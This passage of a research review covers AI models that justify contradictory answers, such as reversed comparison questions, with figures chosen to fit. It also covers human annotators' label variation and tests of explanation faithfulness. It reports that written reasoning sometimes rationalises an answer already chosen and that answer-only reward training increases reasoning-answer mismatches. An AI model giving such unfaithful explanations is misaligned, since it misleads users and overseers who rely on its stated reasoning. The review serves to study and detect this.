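In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" in both orders, without asking for explanations. They also asked separately for each river's length. Comparing the models' own numbers would have given more correct answers than their direct comparisons did. The order of the two names was the strongest of the misleading influences tested, and Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item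 was in the position the model preferred. So a model can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the facts it can recall. The models followed their numbers more consistently when they reasoned step by step. In Arcuschin and colleagues' test, the models always reason first, but the numbers they give often change.

Each explanation may well be true of some pairs. A recall effect could explain many of the changed page counts and dates, but it does not explain well why Gemini treated latitude as a sensible standard for one question about the Ajay River and not for the other.

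### Ambiguity, chance and forced answers

Some flagged pairs could result from unclear questions. Arcuschin and colleagues revised their ambiguity filter over five rounds of reading questions by hand, and the range of rates fell from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5%. Many of the pairs counted in the earlier versions therefore probably came from ambiguous questions.

In a random sample of 200 final pairs, one researcher still judged 2.0% ambiguous, and a second judged 1.5%. The researchers point out that this is well below the rates of flagged pairs for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But it is well above the rates for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, so ambiguous questions could in principle account for all of their flagged pairs. One of the published examples is ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 64,000 thinking tokens, usually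 answered both that the city of Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 27 square kilometres, and English Wikipedia gives it as 59. The researchers reply that the model still chose between such figures to suit its answer.

A further test addressed the objection that "south of" is unclear for places on different continents. It used 2,650 new pairs of places with nearly the same longitude for questions about latitude, and nearly the same latitude for questions about longitude. The share of flagged pairs was 9.06% for GPT-4o-mini, 4.72% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

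Chance is another possible source. A model that guessed yes 60% of the time would give at least 15 yeses in 20 responses for about one pair in eight, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's rate. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers generated up to 100 responses per question and found that 76% of the flagged pairs, on average, still met the conditions. For DeepSeek R1, 13 of 18 did. They didn't run this check on GPT-4o-mini, but its rate fell by 0.6 percentage points when they used five responses per question instead of ten. Guessing would have raised it to about one in six, so chance is probably not the main cause.

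The results depend little on the judge model, which only had to identify the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, gave the same label as the original judge for 99.3% of responses from three models, and the rates differed by at most 0.1 points. The thresholds matter somewhat more. The paper reports that the models' ranking stayed the same under 20 threshold combinations, but its figures show Gemini 1.5 Pro overtaking Claude 3.5 Haiku when the required gap rises from 40 to 60 points.

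The instructions also required a yes or no, even if the model could not determine the answer. In another run, the model could answer "N/A" when neither was clearly right.

| Model | Yes or no only | "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.03% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 4.76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 2.01% |

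Arcuschin and colleagues describe the reduction as slight for most models. That description fits GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell by half and ChatGPT-4o's by almost 90%. Many of those two models' contradictions seem to have occurred because the models had to answer questions they would otherwise have left open.

### Criticism and newer models

There doesn't seem to be a published critique of this experiment. The paper cites an older, more general objection, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, by the blogger nostalgebraist (2024). He accepts that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but thinks people wrongly conclude that it isn't worth reading. Arcuschin and colleagues partly agree. They stress that most of the reasoning they examined was faithful, and recommend using it to reject unreliable answers, not to certify correct ones.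 They also concede that their prompts don't come from real users, although the paper's title includes the phrase "in the wild".

All the models in the table are out of date, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the models of 2026. Two studies from July 2026 examine related behavior. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on leading questions. The older models tended to agree, but much of this tendency disappeared when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", so part of it was a habit of answering "yes". The newest models tended to resist the leading wording, whether the answers were words or letters.

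In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, 18 dilemmas with no correct answer and two options labelled A and B, then swapped the labels. Through Anthropic's subscription software, Opus 4.8 mostly chose the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, so its choice of option reversed. A model with no preference would do this on about six by chance. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.8 did it on four. Fable 5 chose the same option 93% of the time on a dilemma where Opus 4.8 answered B in every response. The models gave only a letter, so the study can't show whether they would also write reasons for both choices.

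## Human annotators who justify different labels

Two people can read the same pair of sentences, choose opposite labels and explain their choices well, so a test that counts every such conflict as a fault will overcount faults. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" for these cases, because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid. The explanations in e-SNLI are of little use for studying such variation, since its annotators had to justify a label they were given.

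### One hypothesis, several readings

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had people explain labels they had chosen themselves. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 122 sentence pairs from MultiNLI and 1,415 explanations by 48 annotators, with at least ten annotators for each pair. Annotators decided whether the hypothesis was most likely true, most likely false, or could be either, and could choose more than one option.

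In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis is that he has "a very large pundit following" because of this stance. The labels were split almost evenly, and the explanations included:

- for entailment, that "most pundits" could mean a very large following
- for neutral, that a majority needn't be large, since he might have two followers out of three pundits in total
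- for contradiction, that he might have a large following, but one event wouldn't win it overnight

The annotators disagree about whether "most" implies "very large". They also judge different claims, because the hypothesis asserts both that Stephanopoulos has a large following and that his stance is the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found this second cause of conflict in 28 of the 122 pairs.

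The explanations for entailment and contradiction are also compatible, since the annotator who chose contradiction accepts that the following might be large. Comparing only the labels would show a contradiction that a careful comparison of the explanations would rule out. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions to avoid such false alarms.

Annotators also chose the same label for very different reasons in 16 cases, about 13% of the dataset. In one, the premise is a complaint about being sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is talking about winter, and another because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer.

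Jiang and colleagues selected 110 of the 122 pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so these rates are higher than they would be for ordinary pairs. But labels also varied on the other 12, which earlier annotators had labeled unanimously. A few of the conflicts were mistakes, because the annotator had misread the sentences in six responses.

### Labels that survive a second look

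In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate reasonable variation in labels from error. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

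The annotators originally gave the 500 pairs an average of 1.76 different labels each, or 878 in total. Removing the errors left 749. Another rule, which required at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation, left 642. Since no pair can have more than three labels, at least 71 pairs (14%) must have kept two or more under this rule. The true number is probably about twice that, because most of these pairs likely kept two labels, not three. The 500 pairs came from a pool on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

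Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr into eight categories of reasoning, such as inferring from world knowledge or pointing out that the premise doesn't mention something. They compared four annotators from each dataset, who all chose the same label on 43.75% of the sentence pairs from VariErr and 21.74% of those from LiveNLI. The datasets differ in their sentence pairs, instructions and annotators, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Even when all four annotators agreed on the label, the explanations in 24% of the possible pairings in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI belonged to different categories.

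### The same reason for different labels

Hong and colleagues also found people who gave the same reason for different labels. In one example, the hypothesis was that an author's hunches about agency management "weren't realistic". One annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't settle whether the hunches were realistic. Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." That reason supports neutral, so the second annotator's explanation doesn't seem to match the label.

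A single annotator can also justify different labels for the same hypothesis. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports on 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral. Five annotators judged each hypothesis first against the caption and later against the photograph, explaining their label both times. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85. Given the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five annotators chose neutral for the hypothesis that a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photograph, one chose entailment because the man was hunting, two chose contradiction because he was shooting and not posing, and two stayed neutral.

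Riedler and colleagues then compared each annotator's two explanations for the 170 pairs on which the pattern of disagreement had changed.

| Change from caption to photograph | Explanation pairs |
|---|---|
| Different label, different reason | 414 |
| Same label, same reason | 234 |
| Same label, different reason | 157 |
| Different label, same reason | 14 |
| Unclear | 31 |

The 414 cases in the first row aren't self-contradictions, because the annotator had different evidence each time. The 14 cases where the annotator gave the same reason for different labels are harder to defend. In one, an annotator chose neutral for the caption because the people "could be in Colorado", then chose contradiction for the photograph because "There is no evidence it is Colorado". The instructions call for neutral when evidence is missing. Riedler and colleagues suggest that the annotator may have understood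 the labels differently. The count of 14 is uncertain, since two researchers who sorted the same 101 explanation pairs agreed on only 89% of them.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar fault in GPT-3, a now long outdated OpenAI model. GPT-3 labelled one hypothesis a contradiction, with the explanation that the hypothesis "may or may not have been true". In a small sample, 68% of its explanations for contradiction labels supported the label, compared with 88% for the other two labels.

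### EVADE: using models to find labelling errors

VariErr's two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, replaced the annotators with four language models, two Llama and two Qwen. The method has three steps:

1. For each sentence pair, a model writes every distinct explanation it can for each of the three labels. It may decline if it can't reasonably justify a label.
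2. The model scores each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it justifies its label.
3. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold.

The models almost never declined to explain a label. Three explained all three labels for practically every pair, and the fourth explained 2.87 on average. An explanation is therefore almost no evidence that the label is reasonable, as with NILE's generators. The VariErr annotators stood by only 749 of the 1,500 possible labels, so about half of the labels the models justified had no support from the annotators.

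The second step has to remove these, but the scores depend on whether the model scores the explanations separately or together. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own explanations an average score of 0.85 when it scored them one at a time, and 0.65 when it scored all its explanations for a pair together. An argument for a wrong label probably looks better without competing arguments beside it.

Zuo and colleagues checked the scores against the labels that VariErr's annotators had rejected. The best setup did better than chance but was far from reliable. The annotators had rejected 31 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect, compared with about 24 for an older method and 15 for random ranking.

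They also removed suspect labels from the VariErr data and trained small classifiers to predict how 100 people would label other pairs. In one of the better results, the F1 score rose from 62.5 to 67.6, whereas removing the errors people had identified lowered it to 61.3. But the predicted proportions of the three labels moved slightly further from the human proportions, so there is mixed evidence that the cleaned data represent human variation better.

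### Scenarios that reconcile a contradiction

"Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" seem contradictory, but both can be true if she buys it for her coworkers. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) tested whether 13 language models could write scenarios that reconcile such pairs. They started with 275 sentence pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label among 100 annotators. Annotators were not unanimous on any pair, and on average only 62% chose that label. The test used the 195 pairs that a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, also labelled contradictory.

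A scenario succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- The premise and the scenario together entail the hypothesis.
- The scenario doesn't contradict the premise.

The second condition stops a model from succeeding by repeating the hypothesis, which the judge has already found to contradict the premise. Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model without reasoning to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. Pairs that more people had called contradictory were harder to reconcile.

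The first condition is stricter than reconciliation requires, because a scenario must make the hypothesis likely and not merely be compatible with both statements. The share of pairs that can be reconciled may therefore be higher than the success rates. The judge also makes mistakes. Two researchers rated 104 scenarios and agreed on 79, and the judge matched them on 82% of those 79.

Asking whether both could be true in an ordinary situation is also a useful way to check a model's explanations. Both explanations in Yeh and colleagues' skier example could easily be true, but no photograph can both contain people and contain none. For many other pairs, a determined reader can invent a scenario in which both are true, so it matters how far-fetched the scenario is. The two conditions don't measure this.

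### How often does one person do it?

Two annotators can disagree without either contradicting themselves, because each may apply one reading consistently. The explanations in an inconsistent pair, however, come from the same model. To test people the same way, someone would have one annotator explain their labels for several hypotheses about the same premise, then check whether the explanations could all be true. There doesn't seem to be any published count of how often people fail this test.

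Some evidence suggests that label variation comes mainly from differences between people. An earlier version of the LiveNLI paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), reports that annotators chose just one label in 83% of responses. Choosing several labels isn't necessarily contradictory. One annotator chose both entailment and contradiction for the claim that thousands of people come to see a museum's wax models. The annotator explained that a museum probably needs thousands of visitors to stay open, but that visitors to a big museum might come for something else.

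VariErr provides the closest thing to a rate of self-contradiction: its annotators failed to uphold 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 11.4%. Some were slips. One annotator had labelled a pair about Jesuits in Asia both entailment and contradiction, and the explanation for entailment was about a speaker who "does not understand", so it was probably meant for another pair. Others were changes of mind. One annotator had decided that newspaper preprints can't cost $5 because the premise mentions 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected this reasoning, presumably after noticing that the premise gives only a possible low price. Withdrawing an explanation after reading other people's is different from asserting two that conflict, so 11.4% isn't itself a rate of self-contradiction.

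Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed VariErr in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that the four annotators differed widely in how often they rejected their own explanations, but the rate barely varied between sentence pairs. On ambiguous pairs, annotators were more likely to depart from the consensus label but less likely to reject their own explanations.

People can be much less stable on more interpretive tasks. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task weeks or months later. The expert's earlier and later labels agreed at only 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three language models scored 0.50 to 0.85, though they repeated the task almost immediately. The study had only one human reader, and the task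 has no correct answers.

Psychologists have also shown that people will justify an answer they didn't give. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. In an earlier experiment, which *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. When the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, participants reported the swap in only 13% of trials. Both experiments relied on deception, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves without it.

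## Why models can justify either answer: causes the cases share

When a model contradicts itself, it has usually produced a plausible reason for each of two answers that can't both be right. Five features of the models' design and training could explain this, and each has support from some of the cases:

- The model learned from justifications that people wrote for a label someone else had chosen. e-SNLI's annotators worked this way, and NILE's generators learned from them to argue for all three labels on every input.
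- Certain phrasings signal a label cheaply. An e-SNLI explanation that begins "Just because" almost always goes with "neutral", so a generator can fit its label without a good argument.
- The model processes each input separately, and nothing makes it use the same facts twice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one film different dates depending on which film the question named first.
- Training rewarded only the answer. In several vision-language models, mismatches between reasoning and answer became more common during such training.
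- The model settles on an answer before it writes the explanation. Predict-then-explain models do this by design, and Arcuschin and colleagues suspect it in models that lean towards yes or no.

Several of these may contribute to the same contradiction.

### Arguments for any label

NILE could generate a justification for every label, which is unsurprising because it had a separate generator for each. But EVADE's general-purpose models did almost the same without training for the task. Training on justifications for a given label therefore seems sufficient for this ability, but not necessary. A useful experiment would compare a generator trained on e-SNLI with one trained on explanations of labels that annotators had chosen themselves, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

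The evidence about phrasing is more direct. When Kumar and Talukdar swapped NILE's explanations for unrelated ones with the same labels, one version lost only 3.5 points of accuracy, so a generator for that system mainly needed to produce wording that fit the label. Phrasing probably explains less about the image models, because an explanation like "The man is wearing modern clothing" has no wording specific to the answer "no".

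### Words that change the answer but not the explanation

If adding a word to the input changes a model's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this. In one example, the premise describes a musician in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted neutral because "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicted contradiction. That label is correct because the suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

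The test works as follows:

1. A second network, the editor, proposes words to insert, with four candidates at each of four random positions.
2. The researchers also try random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs.
3. The model labels and explains each new input.
4. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the label has changed and none of the inserted words appear in it.

A search for exact words could miss paraphrases, but the researchers checked 800 examples by hand and found none.

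They tested four designs, all based on T5-base. The table gives the results on e-SNLI.

| Design | Inputs whose label changed | Inserted words missing, among changed labels | Inserted words missing, among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, generator doesn't receive the label | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| Joint model, generator receives the label | 63.8% | 48.6% | 31.1% |
| Separate models, explanation first | 61.2% | 58.3% | 35.6% |
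| Separate models, one explanation per label | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |

On the other two datasets, which both test common sense, the failures in the last column ranged from 43% to 59%. The search tries dozens of insertions per input and would find more failures if it tried more, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. An inserted word might also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on other words. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but expect it to be rare.

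If choosing a label first were the main problem, generators that received the label should have failed more often. Across the three datasets, they failed less often in four of six comparisons. The explanation-first design wasn't reliably better either. These results don't rule out an early choice of label, since a network that writes the explanation first may already have worked out the label, as Kumar and Talukdar argue.

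### Rebuilding the input from the reason

Atanasova and colleagues' other test checks whether a stated reason is enough to produce the same label again. For e-SNLI, they used the templates that Camburu and colleagues had collected for the 2020 search. They turned an explanation of the form "Just because X does not mean Y" into a new input with X as the premise and Y as the hypothesis.

One hypothesis was that people outside a building were having a chat before going in to work. The model predicted neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." From this explanation, the researchers rebuilt the premise as "People are talking" and the hypothesis as "They are having a chat." The model now predicted entailment, explaining that one rephrases the other. The two explanations are inconsistent, and the researchers found them without a reverse explainer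 or a list of contradicting statements.

The first label was reasonable because nothing in the premise showed that the people were going in to work. But the explanation left out that part of the hypothesis and contradicted a statement that the model accepted when it appeared on its own. This fits the idea that a model can use a claim to justify one label without applying it to the next input.

The researchers could rebuild 39% to 45% of e-SNLI inputs, depending on the model. The label changed for 7.7% to 9.7% of all inputs, or roughly 17% to 24% of those they rebuilt. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 14%, which doesn't match its table.) In ComVE, a model has to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense. When the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, 23% to 40% of answers changed. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a rebuilt input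 can leave out context that mattered.

### Which parts of the input matter

Parcalabescu and Frank compare the input words that affect a model's answer with those that affect its explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, has four steps:

1. Hide different combinations of input words and record how the probability of the answer changes. The average change from adding a word back is that word's contribution, known as its Shapley value.
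2. Do the same for each word of the explanation.
3. Scale the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1, and average them over the words of the explanation.
4. Compare the contributions to the answer, *a*, with the contributions to the explanation, *e*:

score = Σ *a*(*j*) *e*(*j*) ÷ [√Σ *a*(*j*)² × √Σ *e*(*j*)²]

The sums run over the input words *j*. A score of 1 means the two sets of contributions have the same pattern, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The score is then 0.21 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.46.

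On 100 examples from e-SNLI, 11 models answered first and then explained their answers. The words that mattered to the answer were nearly unrelated to those that mattered to the explanation, with scores between −0.11 and 0.18. However, nine of the models labelled at most 41% of the examples correctly, when guessing would give 33%. Models that can barely do the task may have no stable basis for their answers, so the low scores are weak evidence about models that can do it.

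Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied the measure to four vision-language models with seven billion parameters each. On ordinary questions about photographs, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions to the answer. When the models wrote explanations, text's share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points and the image's share rose. The shift was larger when the models reasoned before answering. Three of the four models had negative CC-SHAP scores on multiple-choice tasks, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones.

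Parcalabescu and Frank regard it as inconsistent for a model to answer mostly from the text and then use the image to explain the answer. The banana example, in which a model answers "yellow" from a learned association and then cites the picture, would be an extreme case. But even a faithful explanation can be expected to rely somewhat more on the image than the answer does, because the prompt determines the form of the answer, such as a choice between two captions, while the explanation has to describe what is in the picture. The results still show that the answer and the explanation can depend on different parts of the input within a single response.

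### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of faithfulness, including their own, measure self-consistency instead. The insertion and reconstruction tests compare a model's outputs on specially chosen inputs, without examining how the model produced them. A model's answers and explanations could agree or contradict each other whether the same or separate parts of the network produced them. CC-SHAP measures the influence of input words more directly, but it doesn't trace what happens between the input and the output.

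The researchers also ran the tests on the same models, and the results differed widely between tests. For the 7B version of Meta's LLaMA 2, the share of e-SNLI explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others because it rarely changed its answer. An unchanged answer counts as faithful when the researchers reword the reasoning and as unfaithful when they cut it short.

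Atanasova and colleagues had already said that their test isn't a complete measure of faithfulness. In response to the worry about indirect effects, they argue that an explanation should still mention the inserted word, because adding it changed the prediction. This seems right about failures. Inserting a word tests what causes the answer, so an explanation that fails has left out something that made a difference. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the explanation may mention the word and still be wrong about everything else. The disagreement between tests is also less damaging if they measure different things, such as whether an explanation omits a cause and whether the reasoning affects the answer.

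One way to check a test of faithfulness is to try it on models whose reasons are known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such models by editing one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good test should rate the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" as more faithful than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

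In an evaluation on two models and four tasks, all seven measures tested, including the insertion test and CC-SHAP, often did no better than chance. Measures with a continuous score did better than those with a yes/no verdict. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the published formula counts a tie as a failure and yes/no verdicts often tie. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by putting new facts in the prompt, and they generated the explanations to match. The edited models may not always have reasoned as intended. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat any one of these measures as a reliable detector of unfaithful explanations.

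*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 detection methods against expert labels for over 1,000 pieces of reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short beat random guessing in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and both methods that used a judge model did so in all 16. But the experts looked for visible signs such as skipped steps, which were also available to the judge models, so agreement with the labels doesn't show that a method can detect what happened inside the model.

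### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, cutting the reasoning short shouldn't change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model that is now long out of date. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and had it answer immediately. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

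In one multiple-choice algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the reasoning in this case.

The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or added a mistake.

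| Task | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model hardly needed its reasoning. The reasoning may have been a justification for an answer the model already had, though Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful. They also found that smaller models often depended more on their reasoning, presumably because they couldn't answer as well without it.

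*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examines how a model's initial answer might affect its reasoning. It estimates the initial beliefs of three models with seven or eight billion parameters from the probability each model gave to each option before reasoning. When Mistral-7B was confident on commonsense questions, its reasoning was shorter, supported its initial answer more often, and did less to rule out the other options.

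They then gave one model another model's reasoning. They kept only questions where that reasoning contained enough information for an answer and reached a different conclusion from the first model's initial answer. The first model followed the reasoning 38% to 51% of the time when it had been confident, and 57% to 83% of the time when it had been unsure.

This evidence is mostly correlational, because the researchers measured the models' confidence but didn't change it. Questions on which a model is confident may differ in other ways, and a confident model may sometimes be right to reject another model's reasoning. Even so, the results suggest how the strength of a model's initial answer could affect two kinds of contradiction. A strong initial answer may shape the reasoning to fit it, which would let a model justify opposite answers to two versions of a question. When the initial answer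 is weak, the reasoning may support a different one, and would then contradict the model's final answer if the model returned to its first choice.

### Explanations that do reflect the decision

Explanations still differ depending on whether the label is correct. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that were most predictive in simple linear classifiers. On a news-classification task, explanations for correct labels mentioned 53% of the top words supporting the label and 15% of the top words contradicting it. For incorrect labels, the figures were 47% and 25%. The same pattern appeared with film reviews and descriptions of companies, albums and other entities.

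Removing the contradicting words from the news articles raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words. The contradicting words therefore had some effect on its answers. But in the detailed method, Patil defines "supporting" and "contradicting" relative to the simple classifier's label. If DeepSeek-R1 is wrong and the classifier is right, a "contradicting" word may support DeepSeek-R1's wrong answer. This pattern is what we would expect from a model that finds evidence in the text for whichever label it gives.

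In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters edit an input so that their own label would change, then label the edited version. Averaged over three prompts, the success rate on e-SNLI rose from 20% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 51% for the smallest Qwen model to 94% for the largest.

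Larger models were clearly better at predicting what would change their answers. They could do this without any special information about their own decisions, because a model that usually labels pairs correctly can succeed by writing a pair for which the other label is correct, as a competent person could. The finding is also compatible with Lanham and colleagues' result that larger models often depend less on their written reasoning, since a model can predict what would change its answer without reasoning first. When a prompt told the models to identify the important words before editing, their edits overlapped more with words people had highlighted, but the success rate didn't consistently improve.

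Training can improve explanations more directly. Cheah and colleagues rewarded explanations for mentioning an inserted word or hint only when it had changed the answer. They measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the insertions that changed the answer, and 0 if the two are unrelated. For random words, training raised it from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

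Another version of the training taught the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They learned to do this, but still often wrote in their ordinary explanations that the word had no effect. A model may therefore be able to detect an influence that it doesn't mention in its explanation.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers determined which insertions mattered before training and didn't update this as the model changed, so the model's decisions may have shifted towards the old labels. For hints about what the user believes, the paper also reports the same two correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, which may be a copying error. The researchers also didn't test whether the trained models produced fewer inconsistent pairs. A model could mention every inserted word that mattered and still give incompatible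 facts in two explanations.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

The strongest experimental evidence is for phrasing and rewards as causes, but each applies only to some designs. NILE's swap test demonstrates that a system that chooses among explanations can rely on their phrasing instead of their arguments. Several groups trained the same starting model with and without a consistency term in the reward, and found fewer mismatches with it. Answer-only training has been shown to cause mismatches in some small vision-language models, but the experiment with arithmetic problems showed that it doesn't always increase them. Shen and colleagues suggest that it also affects text models, noting that Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B on algebra but had more unfaithful reasoning (26% versus 22%). This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways. Answer-only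 rewards can't explain the contradictions in the e-SNLI models, because those models learned by imitating human explanations.

In all the inconsistent pairs found by asking two questions, the model processed each question separately. This makes contradictions possible, but it doesn't explain why a model recalls one date for the first question and another for the second, or why there can be a mismatch within a single response. In Kalyvas and colleagues' study, keeping the first prediction in the same conversation gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 settings, which hints that linking the two steps can help. A better test would be to include the model's first explanation with the second question and count how many contradictions disappear.

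The answer is certain to come before the explanation only in predict-then-explain models, which are designed to produce the label first. For models that reason first, the results of cutting reasoning short, the studies of initial confidence and the probes on reversed questions are all compatible with an early answer. None of them shows that the early answer caused the particular facts or arguments in a contradictory explanation. To show that, researchers would have to change the model's initial leaning while keeping the question the same, then check whether the stated facts also changed.

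## How the detection methods differ and what their rates mean

The rates 4.51%, 12.88%, 13.49% and 18.4% cannot be ranked as measurements of how often a model contradicts itself, because the studies behind them compared different things, chose their inputs differently and divided by different totals.

| Study and rate | What it compares | Source of the inputs | Who or what decides | Denominator |
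|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues, 4.51% | Two explanations for one premise | A search for contradictions | Exact match with a list of contradicting statements | 9,824 test inputs |
| Jang and colleagues, 12.88% (WT5) | Two explanations for one premise | A search for contradictions | Exact match with a list from different rules | 9,824 test inputs |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, 13.49% (GPT-4o-mini) | Answers to a question and its reversal | Comparisons of little-known items | Three numerical conditions, after a judge model reads each answer | 4,834 pairs of questions |
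| Huang and colleagues, 18.4% (Video-R1-7B) | Reasoning and answer in one response | A video benchmark | A judgement that the reasoning is right and the answer wrong | Responses to the benchmark |
| Cao and colleagues, 8.1% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Reasoning and answer in one response | A spatial benchmark | GPT-5 | Valid responses |
| *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, 5.2% (GPT-4o) | Verdict and explanation | Correct and buggy programs | GPT-4o | 328 reviews |
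| Ye and Durrett, 1.2% (InstructGPT) | Label and explanation | e-SNLI pairs | The researchers, by reading | 250 responses |
| Yeh and colleagues, no rate | Model's explanation and a human one | Altered questions and images | Text overlap and a language model's ratings | None |
| VariErr's annotators, 11.4% | A person's explanation and their later verdict on it | Pairs that had divided earlier annotators | The same person | 1,933 explanations |

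The first two studies are the most alike, but one counts distinct pairs of explanations and the other counts inputs. Rates also depend on the attack used. The newer attack scored about six times as high as the older one on the same model.

The 13.49% rate is for answers, not explanations. To be counted, a pair had to show a pattern over 20 responses, whereas a single hit was enough in the two searches.

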